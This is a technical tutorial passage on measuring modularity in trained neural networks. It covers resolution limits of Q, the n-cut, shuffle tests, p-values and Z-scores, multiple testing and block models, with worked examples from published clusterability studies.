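A common way to look for smaller modules is to multiply the null term by a resolution parameter, γ (gamma):

$$Q_\gamma=\sum_s\left[\frac{w_s}{m}-\gamma\left(\frac{K_s}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary Q. Merging two groups now raises the score only if $w_{12}$ is greater than $\gamma K_1K_2/2m$, so larger values of γ keep smaller groups apart. Separating the two circuits of 100 connections requires γ above 80,000/202² = 1.96.

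The drawback is that a high γ also breaks up large modules. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, prove that sometimes no value of γ avoids both errors. Their argument compares a pair of small modules with a large module that has no internal groups:

1. Each small module has w internal connections, one link to the other and one to the rest of the network. Keeping them apart requires γ > m/[2(w + 1)²].
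2. The large module has M internal connections, placed at random, and almost none leading out. A random division into equal halves would cut about M/2 of its connections, but a search finds a division that cuts only αM, where α is less than ½.
3. Each half has a strength of about M, so the expected weight between them is γM²/2m. Keeping the module whole requires αM to be greater than this, or γ < 2αm/M.
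4. No value of γ satisfies both conditions if M > 4α(w + 1)².

The total weight m cancels in the last step, so the problem doesn't depend on the size of the network. To find α, Lancichinetti and Fortunato use an estimate by Reichardt and Bornholdt for the best two-way division of a random graph. If every node has k connections, α is about ½ − 0.765/√k.

At the pruned network's average of 44 connections per neuron, α is about 0.385. For small circuits of 100 connections, no single γ works if the network also contains a random module with more than 4×0.385×101² ≈ 15,700 connections. If that module has 20,000 connections, half of the network's total, it stays whole only if γ is below 1.54, but the small circuits separate only if γ is above 1.96. Any γ between these values splits the large module and merges the small circuits. A large module that spans many layers would probably split at an even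 lower γ under the ordinary null, because a cut between two layers removes only a small share of its connections.

Even raising γ until the large module breaks into single neurons may not help. Lancichinetti and Fortunato show that the small modules can break up first.

They also tested the method on graphs of 10,000 and 50,000 nodes with built-in groups of very different sizes. In the smaller graphs, the groups had between 10 and 1,000 nodes, and only 10% or 30% of each node's connections led out of its group. At every value of γ, merging and splitting affected at least 10% of the nodes. The partitions the search found had higher scores than the correct ones, so a poor search did not cause these errors. Infomap, a method based on random walks, found the correct groups in the 10,000-node graphs.

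Tuning γ worked well when group sizes varied by a factor of only five, and with the best value it outperformed Infomap. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato chose that value using the known groups, which an analyst of a trained network can't do.

*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats the resolution limit as a reason to interpret modularity cautiously but still use it. Lancichinetti and Fortunato are more pessimistic, because the size of the error is unknown when the true groups are unknown. The survey's position is reasonable for testing whether a network has any large-scale modules, but their objection is stronger when the goal is to list or count the modules.

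### Scores without a global comparison

Some scores don't compare groups with the whole network. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) calls a method resolution-limit-free if the best partition of a network is also the best for any part of the network made up of whole groups. Such a method won't merge two cliques just because the network has grown.

The Constant Potts Model has this property. It compares the number of connections inside a group with a fixed density γ times the number of pairs of neurons in it. Merging two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons raises the score only if $w_{12}$ is greater than $\gamma n_1n_2$, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

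If a single link joins two otherwise isolated circuits of 25 neurons each, the density between them is 1/625 = 0.0016, so any γ above that separates them. The random module with 20,000 connections has about 909 neurons. Its best division into halves has a density of about 0.037 between them, so the module stays whole for any γ below that. Unlike $Q_\gamma$, this method therefore has a wide range of γ, from about 0.0016 to 0.037, that avoids both errors.

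The model avoids the resolution limit, but it still fails when large modules are much sparser than small ones. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that it also failed to recover the correct groups in their graphs with widely varying group sizes. It also has two problems that better null models solve: it doesn't correct for unequal neuron strengths, and in a layered network it counts pairs of neurons that can never connect.

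### Scanning over gamma

Analysts can run the search at many values of γ and look for groups that persist over a range. *Case studies in network community detection* (2017) illustrates why this is useful with the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. One study at the standard setting found five groups, which mainly matched locations along the body. Later work examined the same network at several resolutions.

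In the pruned network with a random module of 20,000 connections, a scan would show the large module whole at γ = 1 and the small circuits separate at γ = 2. An analyst could recover all three modules from the two results together, although neither partition contains them all. The analyst would still have to recognize that the pieces of the large module at γ = 2 are not modules too. Running several seeds should help, because a random module can be cut in many almost equally good ways, so its pieces should vary between runs, while the small circuits should reappear in every run.

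A simple check can also show that no γ could produce a candidate partition. According to *Hierarchical community detection benchmark for heterogeneous inter-community connectivity* (2025), this is the case if the highest density between any two groups exceeds the lowest density within any group. Relative to the null model, these densities are $2mw_{12}/K_1K_2$ between groups and $4mw_s/K_s^2$ within one.

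In the example, the density is 1.96 between the small circuits and 2.0 inside the large module, so the partition passes. But the search already splits the large module at 1.54 by exploiting chance variation inside it. The check can therefore rule out a partition, but it can't guarantee that a search will find one that passes.

Scores at different values of γ aren't comparable, because raising γ lowers the score of any fixed partition. Each value needs its own baseline of randomized networks, searched with the same γ.

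### Reweighting the connections

Berry and colleagues keep the standard score but change the weights, so that links between modules become weaker. They give each connection a new weight in two steps:

1. List all the connections at its two ends.
2. Calculate the share of their total weight that belongs to connections lying on a triangle or a four-edge cycle with it. This share is the new weight.

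Repeated reweighting lowers the weight of links between modules, which lie on few short cycles. In a ring of 1,000 five-node cliques, a search on the original network found only 108 groups. It found 263 after one round of reweighting and all 1,000 after five.

This method is much less suitable for plain layered networks. They are bipartite and have no triangles, so only four-edge cycles count. In a fully connected network, all the connections at either end of a given connection lie on such a cycle with it, so every new weight is 1 and the method erases what training has learned. Even after 90% random pruning, a typical pair of neighbouring connections has at least a 92% chance of lying on a four-edge cycle, so the new weights would be nearly equal unless the surviving connections were strongly clustered. The method is better suited to networks pruned much further.

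Too many rounds also break up larger groups, a problem Berry and colleagues call fracturing. They tested 30 graphs with built-in groups, where 30% of each node's connections led outside its group. The sizes of the detected groups were consistent with the intended distribution in 29 graphs after three rounds, but in only 14 after five.

### Subdividing the groups

Another option is to search for groups within each group already found. Fortunato and Barthélemy did this for five real networks. The number of groups rose from 9 to 57 in a yeast gene network and from 4 to 15 in the nervous system of *C. elegans*, where Q fell from 0.402 to 0.361.

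They checked that every smaller group had more internal connections than expected in the whole network, but this is a weak test. In the pruned image classifier, any two connected neurons of average strength pass it, because they have one internal connection and the expected number is 0.05.

The result depends largely on how the analyst scores each subdivision. One way is to treat the group as a separate network and ignore its outside connections. Splitting the merged pair of 100-connection circuits then gives a Q of 200/201 − 1/2 ≈ 0.50. This is well above 0.27, Reichardt and Bornholdt's approximate estimate for the best two-way split of a random graph with the same 50 neurons and 201 connections.

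The other way is to measure how much the split changes the Q of the whole network. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (Chen, Kuzmin and Szymanski, 2015) describes how Newman's method keeps dividing groups until no split raises this Q. Splitting the two circuits lowers it by 0.000012, so the method leaves them merged. Scoring splits this way keeps the resolution limit. Ignoring the outside connections removes the limit but requires a separate baseline for every group.

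The HQcut method splits a group only if the group's internal Q is significantly higher than that of random networks with the same degrees. But in Berry and colleagues' tests with 30% of connections leading outside their group, HQcut's group sizes were consistent with the intended distribution in only 2 of 30 graphs.

Subdivision also can't repair a module that the first search cut in two. Lancichinetti and Fortunato point out that recovering the true groups would mean splitting some of the detected groups and merging others, without knowing which. Long modules are especially likely to need merging, because, as *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) notes, maximizing modularity over-partitions groups that stretch over many steps. For example, ordinary Q cuts the tracks in the uniform six-layer network in the middle.

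### Normalized cut with a fixed number of groups

The n-cut has no term that depends on the total weight of the network, so it doesn't have the same resolution limit. The analyst sets the scale by choosing the number of groups. Merging two groups never raises the n-cut, and putting all the neurons into one group lowers it to 0, so minimizing it can't determine how many groups to use.

In the ring of 30 cliques, the true partition has 30 groups and an n-cut of 30×2/22 = 2.73. With the 12 groups that Filan and colleagues use, the lowest n-cut is 0.45, from six groups of two cliques and six of three. Keeping eleven cliques separate and putting the other 19 together gives 1.00. Minimizing the n-cut therefore favors balanced groups, even if that means merging every clique with another.

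The n-cut balances groups by strength. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* contrasts it with RatioCut, which divides by the number of nodes. In the pruned image classifier, an average neuron in the first hidden layer has four times the strength of an average pixel, so a group of pixels needs about four times as many nodes as a group of those neurons to have the same strength.

Small circuits can still form their own groups if they are nearly isolated. A circuit with 100 internal connections and two leading out adds only 2/202 ≈ 0.01 to the n-cut, so minimizing the n-cut strongly favors separating it. The circuit with a strength of 1,300 has nine times as many internal connections as expected by chance, but 1,100 of its 1,300 connection ends lead out, so it adds 0.85. Groups in the pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout add 0.70 on average. Giving this circuit one of the 12 groups therefore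 does little to lower the n-cut, and a search will probably leave it inside a larger group.

This happens because the n-cut has no null term. The expected contribution is 0.98 for a random group with the circuit's strength and 0.92 for a random group with a twelfth of the total strength. A small group therefore has to be much further below its own chance level to score as well as a large one.

### What a low score says about small circuits

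A low maximum Q does rule out some large modules. If two halves of a network have equal strength and a fraction x of the weight runs between them, the division has a Q of ½ − x. A maximum of 0.15 means at least 35% of the weight crosses any such division, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This assumes that the search came close to the true maximum.

The modularity score Q provides almost no information about small circuits. Ten isolated circuits of 100 connections would hold only 1,000 of the pruned network's 40,000 connections, so they could add at most 0.025 to Q. By comparison, the estimated chance score for a random graph with the same density is 0.14. Even if every circuit had its own group, variation between runs could easily hide its contribution. Finding circuits of this size requires a method that examines parts of the network separately, or a test of particular neurons that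 the analyst has other reasons to suspect.

A low score also doesn't rule out modules that aren't separate sets of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for parts that they could disable to impair one task but not another. They compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

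In networks with tanh neurons, disabling selected sets of neurons gave a separation score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when Saha and colleagues disabled groups of directions in the space of neuron activity, and to 0.47 when those directions no longer had to be perpendicular. Each direction can involve every neuron, so a graph with neurons as nodes can't represent these modules as separate groups. Their method uses the tasks to learn the directions, which gives it more freedom than a search over neurons, but they measured the separation on held-out data.

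### Why scores of different networks are not comparable

Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest using modularity only to compare partitions with the same number of modules. One reason is that Q can rise with the number of modules alone. In the ring of cliques, the true partition has a Q of 0.81 with ten cliques, 0.88 with 30 and 0.91 with 1,000, although every clique is equally dense and has the same number of links to its neighbours.

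Changing the size of a neural network changes both the chance score and the resolution limit. Suppose we double the width of each of the four hidden layers to 512 neurons and again prune 90% of the weights. The network now has about 119,000 connections, and the average per neuron rises from 44 to 84. The estimated chance Q falls from 0.14 to 0.10, so the wider network could have a lower Q even if its score were further above chance. The lower resolution scale rises from 141 to 244 connections, so the two isolated circuits of 150 connections, which stayed separate in the original network, would now merge.

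Fixing the number of groups doesn't make n-cuts comparable either. With 12 groups, Filan and colleagues' untrained VGGs scored lower (8.45 to 8.63) than their plain MNIST networks trained with pruning but without dropout (8.88). Ranking the networks by n-cut alone would therefore make a VGG with random weights look more modular than a trained plain network.

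## Computing significance and the size of the effect

After choosing a score, a search and a baseline, the analyst computes a p-value and an effect size. The p-value is the probability that a randomized network would score at least as high as the real one. The effect size measures how much more modular the real network is than the randomized ones. A large network can have a statistically significant score even when its groups are barely separated, while a small network may fall short of significance despite having clear groups.

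### The p-value and its floor

1. Search the real network for groups and record its best score.
2. Make N randomized copies of the network.
3. Search each copy with the same algorithm, settings and number of runs.
4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the real network, meaning an n-cut at least as low or a Q at least as high. Call this number b.
5. Compute

$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

If the real network were another random copy, it would be equally likely to hold any of the N + 1 ranks. The chance that b or fewer copies score at least as high would then be (b + 1)/(N + 1), or less if there are ties. Without the added 1s, p would be 0 whenever b is 0, but a finite number of copies can't show that the probability is zero.

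With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.0196 for 50 shuffles, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.0031 for 320. A network whose modularity score is barely higher than those of all 50 of its shuffles gets the same p-value as one whose score is much higher.

The number of copies also limits the precision of the estimated p-value. If the true p-value is 0.05, then b is typically 5 ± 2 with 100 copies and 50 ± 7 with 1,000. A hundred copies are enough for a clear result but not for one near the significance threshold.

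Unequal search effort can produce a false positive. Suppose a network is no more modular than its 50 shuffles, and all the variation in score comes from the search. If the analyst keeps the best of ten runs for the real network but runs the search only once on each shuffle, the real network has a 10/60, or 17%, chance of scoring highest, instead of 2%. Filan and colleagues raised the number of k-means starts from 10 to 100 for large image networks because the clustering was less stable. Anyone who increases the number of starts for the real network has to increase it equally for the shuffles.

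The analyst doesn't need to search for groups if they come from another source, such as a record of which neurons respond to which inputs. The analyst can then keep the network fixed, shuffle the group labels among the neurons of each layer and recompute Q. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) describes a permutation test of this kind.

### When the Z-score misleads

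The Z-score is the distance between the real network's score and the mean score of its copies, in standard deviations of the copies' scores. If x is the real score, and μ and σ are the copies' mean and standard deviation, then Z = (x − μ)/σ for Q. For the n-cut the sign is reversed, Z = (μ − x)/σ, so that for both measures a positive Z means the real network is more modular than the average copy.

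Z is unbounded, so it can show whether the network's Q exceeds that of every shuffle by a little or a lot. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, warn against using the normal distribution to convert Z into a p-value, because the highest Q of randomized graphs has a peaked distribution that isn't normal. Under a normal distribution, a Z of 2 would correspond to p = 0.023.

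Z also depends on how much the copies vary. A few shuffled copies with tiny disconnected fragments can inflate σ and hide a real difference. A null model whose copies are nearly alike can give a trivial difference a very large Z. In the weighted configuration model of Silva and colleagues, for example, multiplying the weights by 100 makes both the average and the spread of the randomized Q about ten times smaller, so a positive Z grows more than tenfold.

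Network size has a similar effect. Suppose we divide two fully connected layers of 100 neurons each into two fixed, equal groups. If we repeatedly shuffle normally distributed weights, the share of absolute weight inside the groups has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the standard deviation falls to about 0.04 points. An excess of 0.2 percentage points over the shuffled average is therefore about half a standard deviation in the small network and five in the large one.

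### Six networks trained on ImageNet

Filan and colleagues tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared each network with 100 shuffled versions of it, dividing every network into 12 groups. The gaps, Z-scores and shares below are calculated from their published n-cuts.

| Network | Trained | Shuffles (mean ± SD) | Gap | Z | p | Weight leaving a group, trained / shuffled |
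|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 5.0% | 22 | 0.01 | 65% / 68% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 4.2% | 8 | 0.01 | 61% / 64% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7.2% | 2.2 | 0.01 | 66% / 71% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.9% | 57 | 0.01 | 52.7% / 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 1.4% | 60 | 0.01 | 34.4% / 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 1.1% | 4.6 | 0.02 | 24.2% / 24.5% |

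ResNet-18 has the largest gap and the smallest Z. ResNet-50 has a gap one fifth the size and a Z of about 60. Both have p = 0.01 because both scored as more modular than all 100 shuffles, so the p-value can't show which result is stronger.

The Z of 60 is uncertain because the published standard deviation of 0.001 is rounded. The unrounded value could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which puts Z between 40 and 120. Under a normal distribution, a Z of 60 would correspond to a p-value with more than 700 zeros after the decimal point, but 100 shuffles are too few to support a p-value that small.

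The normal distribution can fail in practice, as with Inception-V3. Its p-value of 0.02 is 2/101, so one of the 100 shuffles scored at least as well as the trained network. If the shuffles' scores were normally distributed, the chance of at least one lying 4.6 standard deviations below their mean would be around 1 in 4,000, and still only about 1 in 1,000 after allowing for rounding, so the distribution more likely has a long tail.

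The tiny spread for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 may come from their depth. They have enough layers to be split into 12 blocks of whole layers, and shuffling doesn't change the n-cut of such a partition. If the search mostly divides the shuffled networks at layer boundaries, their scores will be almost identical, and small departures from the boundaries could give a very high Z.

Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six networks, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. The shuffled networks support this explanation. A fixed partition into 12 groups has an expected n-cut of 11, and the shuffled networks are already 8.06 below that. The way training arranges the weights lowers the n-cut by only another 0.03.

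### Converting the score to shares of weight

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, as in the last column of the table, can show that a highly significant division is weak. For the pruned plain networks trained on MNIST with dropout, the n-cuts are on average 23 standard deviations below those of the shuffles. Yet about 70% of a typical group's connection weight goes to other groups, compared with 77% in the shuffles.

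The six-neuron network has the opposite combination. Only 20% of its tracks' weight leads out, compared with an average of 33% in its shuffles. But 6 of its 36 possible shuffles score equally well, so p = 6/36 = 0.17. (The 36 include the original arrangement, so the formula doesn't need the extra 1s.)

Reporting the shares for the trained and shuffled networks, along with the p-value, would show both the size of the effect and its significance. The analyst should also report the share of the whole network's weight that crosses group boundaries, because the n-cut counts every group equally and a few small groups can distort the average.

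### Normalized Q

In their 2005 work on evolved networks, Kashtan and Alon rescaled Q so that networks of different sizes and densities would be easier to compare:

$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

$Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average Q of randomized networks, and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest Q possible for a network with the same degrees. A score of 0 means the network is as modular as the average randomized network, and a score of 1 means it is as modular as its degrees allow.

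$Q_{\text{max}}$ is hard to define because the analyst has to decide which networks count as possible. The six-neuron network has a Q of 0.30. Of its 36 shuffles, six have a best Q of 0.30, eight of 0.22, sixteen of 0.14 and six of 0, so the mean, $Q_{\text{rand}}$, is 0.16. The table gives the network's normalized score under four definitions of the maximum.

| Networks allowed when finding the maximum | $Q_{\text{max}}$ | $Q_m$ |
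|---|---|---|
| The same weights, rearranged within each layer | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| The same neuron strengths and the same layers | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| The same neuron strengths, with any two neurons connected | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| Any network at all | 1 | 0.17 |

The network counts as perfectly modular or only slightly modular, depending on the definition. Kashtan and Alon's definition is closest to the one in the third row, which allows connections that a layered architecture rules out.

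For larger networks, finding $Q_{\text{max}}$ usually requires another search, over arrangements of the connections as well as partitions. If that search stops too early, $Q_{\text{max}}$ comes out too low and the normalized score too high.

The rescaling also changes comparisons between sparse and dense networks. By the earlier estimates for random graphs, the chance Q of the plain MNIST network is 0.04 before pruning and 0.46 with 1% of the weights left. If $Q_{\text{max}}$ is set to 1, a Q 0.10 above chance gives a normalized score of 0.10 in the dense network and 0.19 in the sparse one.

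A positive normalized score isn't evidence of modules, because many random networks score above the random average. Reichardt and Bornholdt's *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* gives expected values for random graphs, but these are likewise only a minimum that a modular network has to exceed.

### Shuffles are not training runs

A shuffle test applies to a single trained network. Running 10,000 shuffles instead of 50 makes the p-value for that network more precise, but it gives no information about what another training run would produce. For claims about a training method, each independently trained network counts as one observation.

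Filan and colleagues usually trained five networks per setting and sometimes ten. If all five are more modular than their shuffles, the true proportion of training runs that would be could be as low as 55%, the one-sided 95% confidence limit. With ten out of ten, the limit rises to 74%. They had only one copy of each ImageNet network, so they couldn't measure how much ResNet-50's score would vary if it were retrained.

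The variation between training runs can be larger than the variation among shuffles. In the experiments with four groups, pruned networks trained on MNIST without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.000, with a standard deviation of 0.035 between training runs. Their shuffles averaged 2.042, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the shuffles but only 1.2 times that of the training runs, which helps explain why three of the ten networks did not have a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.

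Two training methods should be compared by the scores of the trained networks, not by the number of significant results. With dropout, all ten networks scored significantly better than their shuffles, compared with seven of ten without it. If dropout had no effect, the three failures would all fall in the group without dropout about 11% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence. The scores are much stronger evidence. The dropout networks averaged 1.840 with a standard deviation of 0.015, while their shuffles averaged almost the same as the others' (2.039). The average scores of the two groups of trained networks differ by 0.16, more than four times the larger of the two groups' standard deviations.

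With five networks per method, a permutation test can give a p-value no smaller than 1/252, because there are 252 ways to divide ten networks into two sets of five. Treating 250 shuffles as 250 observations would give a far smaller p-value, but that value would be meaningless because the shuffles come from only five networks.

### Many tests at once

Testing many networks produces some false positives. In their main experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Filan and colleagues tested 210 networks against 50 shuffles each. If none differed from its shuffles, about 4 (210/51) would beat all 50 by luck. In fact, 70 did: 47 plain networks, 13 small CNNs and 10 VGGs. Luck could explain some of these individual results, but it can't explain the overall finding.

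Ten of the 13 successes among small CNNs came from unpruned networks trained with an L2 penalty, all of which succeeded. The other three were scattered among the remaining 70 networks, where we would expect about 1.4 successes by chance. Those three are not evidence that small CNNs trained without an L2 penalty are ever modular.

Correcting for multiple tests requires more shuffles than running a single test. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 210 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00024, and reaching it takes at least 4,199 shuffles. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If 70 of 210 p-values are tied at the lowest possible value, they pass at the 5% level only if that value is at most 70 × 0.05/210 = 0.0167. With 50 shuffles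 the lowest value is 0.0196, so all 70 fail, but with 100 shuffles they could all pass.

Testing each setting as a whole avoids much of this problem. If a setting had no effect, the chance that all five of its networks would score as more modular than all 50 of their shuffles is (1/51)⁵, or about 3 in a billion, which is small enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction. This calculation is valid only if the analysis includes every training run, so it doesn't apply to the L2 settings where Filan and colleagues retrained networks that had an n-cut near zero.

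Trying several settings also counts as multiple testing. An analyst who tries five values of the resolution parameter γ and reports the lowest p-value has run five tests. One remedy is to fix γ in advance. Another is to convert the score at each γ to a Z-score, take the highest of the five, and do the same for every shuffle. Comparing the real network's highest Z-score with the shuffles' highest Z-scores then gives a p-value that accounts for the choice of γ.

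### A significant score with meaningless groups

A p-value for Q tests whether the network as a whole is more modular than its random copies, not whether the groups are real. Peixoto (2021) illustrates this with a random graph containing one planted clique, a set of nodes that all connect to one another. The graph's highest Q is significant (p = 0.002) because the clique is real, but the best partition also divides the rest of the graph into groups that are noise.

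Finding groups at all is even weaker evidence. *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) reports that maximizing modularity found at least two groups in every simulated network with ten or more nodes and in every randomized version of those networks.

The test can also miss real groups. Zhang and Moore (2014), in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, compare two graphs with 5,000 nodes and an average of three edges per node. One is random, and the other has two groups, with edges five times as likely within a group as between groups. The true groups have a Q of 0.333, but a search of the random graph finds a partition with a Q of 0.391. Searching the graph with real groups gives a similar Q, for a partition that differs from the true groups. Zhang and Moore conclude that the usual p-values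 don't work here.

Their solution keeps Q but replaces the single best partition with a consensus of many good ones. They give each partition a probability proportional to $e^{\beta mQ}$, where m is the number of edges and a larger β gives more weight to high-scoring partitions. They then calculate how likely each node is to belong to each group using belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each node's group probabilities using estimates from its neighbours until the values settle. In a random graph, the high-scoring partitions differ from one another, so at a suitable β every node is equally likely to be in any group and the method reports no structure.

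The consensus often has far fewer groups than the partition Louvain finds. On Epinions, a network of 75,888 nodes, Zhang and Moore found four groups with a Q of 0.429, while Louvain found 949 groups with a Q of 0.430. In random graphs with four edges per node, their method correctly found one group, while the number Louvain found grew with the size of the graph.

There is also a limit to what any method can find. For q equal groups and an average of c edges per node, Zhang and Moore give the critical ratio of the edge probability between groups to that within them as

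$$\epsilon^*=\frac{\sqrt c-1}{\sqrt c-1+q}$$

Above this ratio, no algorithm can do better than chance if there are up to four groups. With five or more, groups may be detectable in principle, but probably not in a reasonable time. For 12 groups and the pruned MNIST network's average of 44 connections, the ratio is 0.32, at which about 78% of a group's connections lead out of it. Weaker groups could exist that no practical method would find. The figure is only a guide, because the formula assumes an unweighted graph without layers.

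### Fitting a statistical model of the groups

Peixoto argues for replacing modularity altogether when the goal is to infer how a network formed. He distinguishes descriptive methods, which look for divisions that score well, from inferential methods, which fit a model of how the connections arose. He thinks inferential conclusions drawn from a descriptive method are usually misleading.

The standard inferential model is the stochastic block model. It assigns each node to a group and makes the probability of an edge depend only on the groups of the two nodes it connects. A degree-corrected version also lets some nodes have more edges than others. Fitting the model means finding the groups that best explain the observed network, with a penalty for added complexity. If dividing the nodes into groups doesn't improve the explanation enough to outweigh the penalty, the best fit is a single group.

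We can measure both sides in bits, the units of information used to describe the network. Recording which of 12 groups each of the 1,818 neurons in the plain MNIST network belongs to takes 1,818 × log₂12 ≈ 6,500 bits. Spread over the pruned network's 40,000 connections, that is 0.16 bits per connection. If x is the share of connections inside 12 groups of equal strength, knowing the groups saves about

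$$x\log_2(12x)+(1-x)\log_2\frac{12(1-x)}{11}$$

bits per connection. The networks trained with dropout have about 30% of their weight inside groups, which gives a saving of 0.29 bits. Their shuffles have 23%, which gives 0.14. The trained groups cover their cost and the shuffled ones don't, so a single calculation does much of the work of the shuffle test. It is only approximate, because it treats shares of weight as shares of connections and ignores both the layers and the cost of recording the connection rates.

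Applying block models to trained networks raises two problems that the earlier corrections to Q also had to solve:

- **Layers.** A block model can group nodes because they connect to the same other groups, even if they have no connections among themselves. Fitted to a plain layered network, it would probably find the layers first. The analyst has to build the layers into the model and look for groups within them.
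- **Units.** Some block models treat a weight as a number of parallel edges. Dividing the six-neuron network into its two tracks then saves 5.6 bits and costs 6, so the division isn't worthwhile. Multiplying every weight by ten raises the saving to 56 bits at the same cost, although the scale is arbitrary. A model of continuous weights avoids this, but the analyst has to choose a distribution for them.

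### The defence of Q

One reply to Peixoto is that maximizing Q is already an inferential method. *Community detection in networks* (2016), which shares its main title with Fortunato and Hric's guide but is a different paper, shows that maximizing modularity is a special case of fitting a block model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the groups that make the observed network most probable.

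In that special case, the expected weight between neurons i and j is $k_ik_j/2m$ times a factor $r_{\text{in}}$ if they share a group and $r_{\text{out}}$ if they don't. Putting them in the same group changes the logarithm of the network's probability by

$$A_{ij}\ln\frac{r_{\text{in}}}{r_{\text{out}}}-(r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{out}})\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}$$

Dividing by the logarithm gives $A_{ij}-\gamma k_ik_j/2m$, the term that appears in Q with a resolution parameter, where

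$$\gamma=\frac{r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{out}}}{\ln(r_{\text{in}}/r_{\text{out}})}$$

In the six-neuron network, the weight within tracks is 1.6 times the expected amount, and the weight between them is 0.4 times. The matching γ is 1.2/ln 4 = 0.87, close to the standard value of 1.

The n-cut has a similar link to inference. Newman (2013) shows in *Community detection and graph partitioning* that two widely used inference methods can be turned into versions of the minimum-cut problem, which existing graph-cutting programs can solve.

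These results don't remove Peixoto's objection. The equivalence for Q holds only if every group has the same two factors and the analyst uses the matching γ. Maximum likelihood also doesn't penalize extra groups, so it can fit noise, just like maximizing Q.

Another reply, from the conference slides *Practices versus modelling*, is that inference is better if its model is appropriate and the analyst uses the model to explain the network, but not otherwise. This is a fair point about trained networks, since nobody has shown that gradient descent produces weights resembling those of a block model. It supports using Q or the n-cut with shuffles to test whether a network's weights are arranged non-randomly, but gives less support to interpreting the particular groups the search returns, because the shuffle test doesn't check them.

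## Testing the procedure on networks with known modules

A modularity test may find no modules in a network that has them. The analyst therefore needs to run exactly the same procedure on a positive control, a network with known modules. If the procedure misses those modules, a null result on another network is little evidence that the network lacks modules.

The six-neuron network fails such a control because its p-value is 0.17, even though it was built with two clear tracks. In larger networks, the choice of settings can also make the result non-significant. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned plain networks into 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all the networks scored as more modular than all their shuffled versions, but with two groups none did.

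### Tasks that reward separate processing

Filan and colleagues built image datasets that they expected to produce modules in networks trained on them. Each "halves" image contains two MNIST digits side by side, squeezed to fit the usual 28×28 pixels. In the "diff" version, the digits come from random classes and the network has to give the last digit of their sum, so the answer for 7 and 8 is 5. In the "same" version, both digits belong to one class and the network only has to name that class.

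Adding the digits requires recognizing both, and the neurons that recognize the left digit need no information about the right one. Filan and colleagues therefore expected networks trained on the diff version to be more clusterable. They made the same datasets from Fashion-MNIST, using the class numbers of the clothing in place of the digits. Each row of the table gives n-cuts averaged over five networks, with each network divided into 12 groups.

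| Dataset | Version | Pruned? | Trained | Shuffles (mean ± SD) | Gap | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Same | No | 10.041 | 10.104 ± 0.027 | 0.06 | 2 of 5 |
| MNIST | Diff | No | 9.874 | 10.312 ± 0.091 | 0.44 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST | Same | Yes | 8.923 | 9.036 ± 0.035 | 0.11 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST | Diff | Yes | 8.460 | 9.181 ± 0.033 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Same | No | 9.782 | 9.919 ± 0.032 | 0.14 | 4 of 5 |
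| Fashion-MNIST | Diff | No | 9.881 | 10.246 ± 0.021 | 0.37 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Same | Yes | 8.447 | 8.800 ± 0.038 | 0.35 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Diff | Yes | 8.637 | 9.046 ± 0.028 | 0.41 | 5 of 5 |

The MNIST results fit the prediction. After pruning, the gap between the networks and their shuffles is more than six times as large for the "diff" version as for the "same" version. On Fashion-MNIST, the pruned gaps are nearly equal, and the networks trained on the "same" version have the lower n-cut.

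For comparison, networks trained on ordinary single images had gaps after pruning of 0.30 on MNIST and 0.35 on Fashion-MNIST. Having to add two items therefore increased the gap by 0.42 for digits but only 0.06 for clothing. One possible reason is that the networks learned the clothing task poorly. They got about 72% of test images right, compared with about 94% for both digit addition and the same version of the clothing task.

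These datasets are a weak positive control because a task can reward separate processing without the trained network developing it. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, for example, networks trained on independent tasks became modular only with activity-dependent noise, and a linear network that only had to copy its inputs stayed non-modular even with that noise. Filan and colleagues report only the scores for the halves datasets. One could check directly whether the groups separate the left pixels from the right ones, as Clune and colleagues did for their evolved retina networks.

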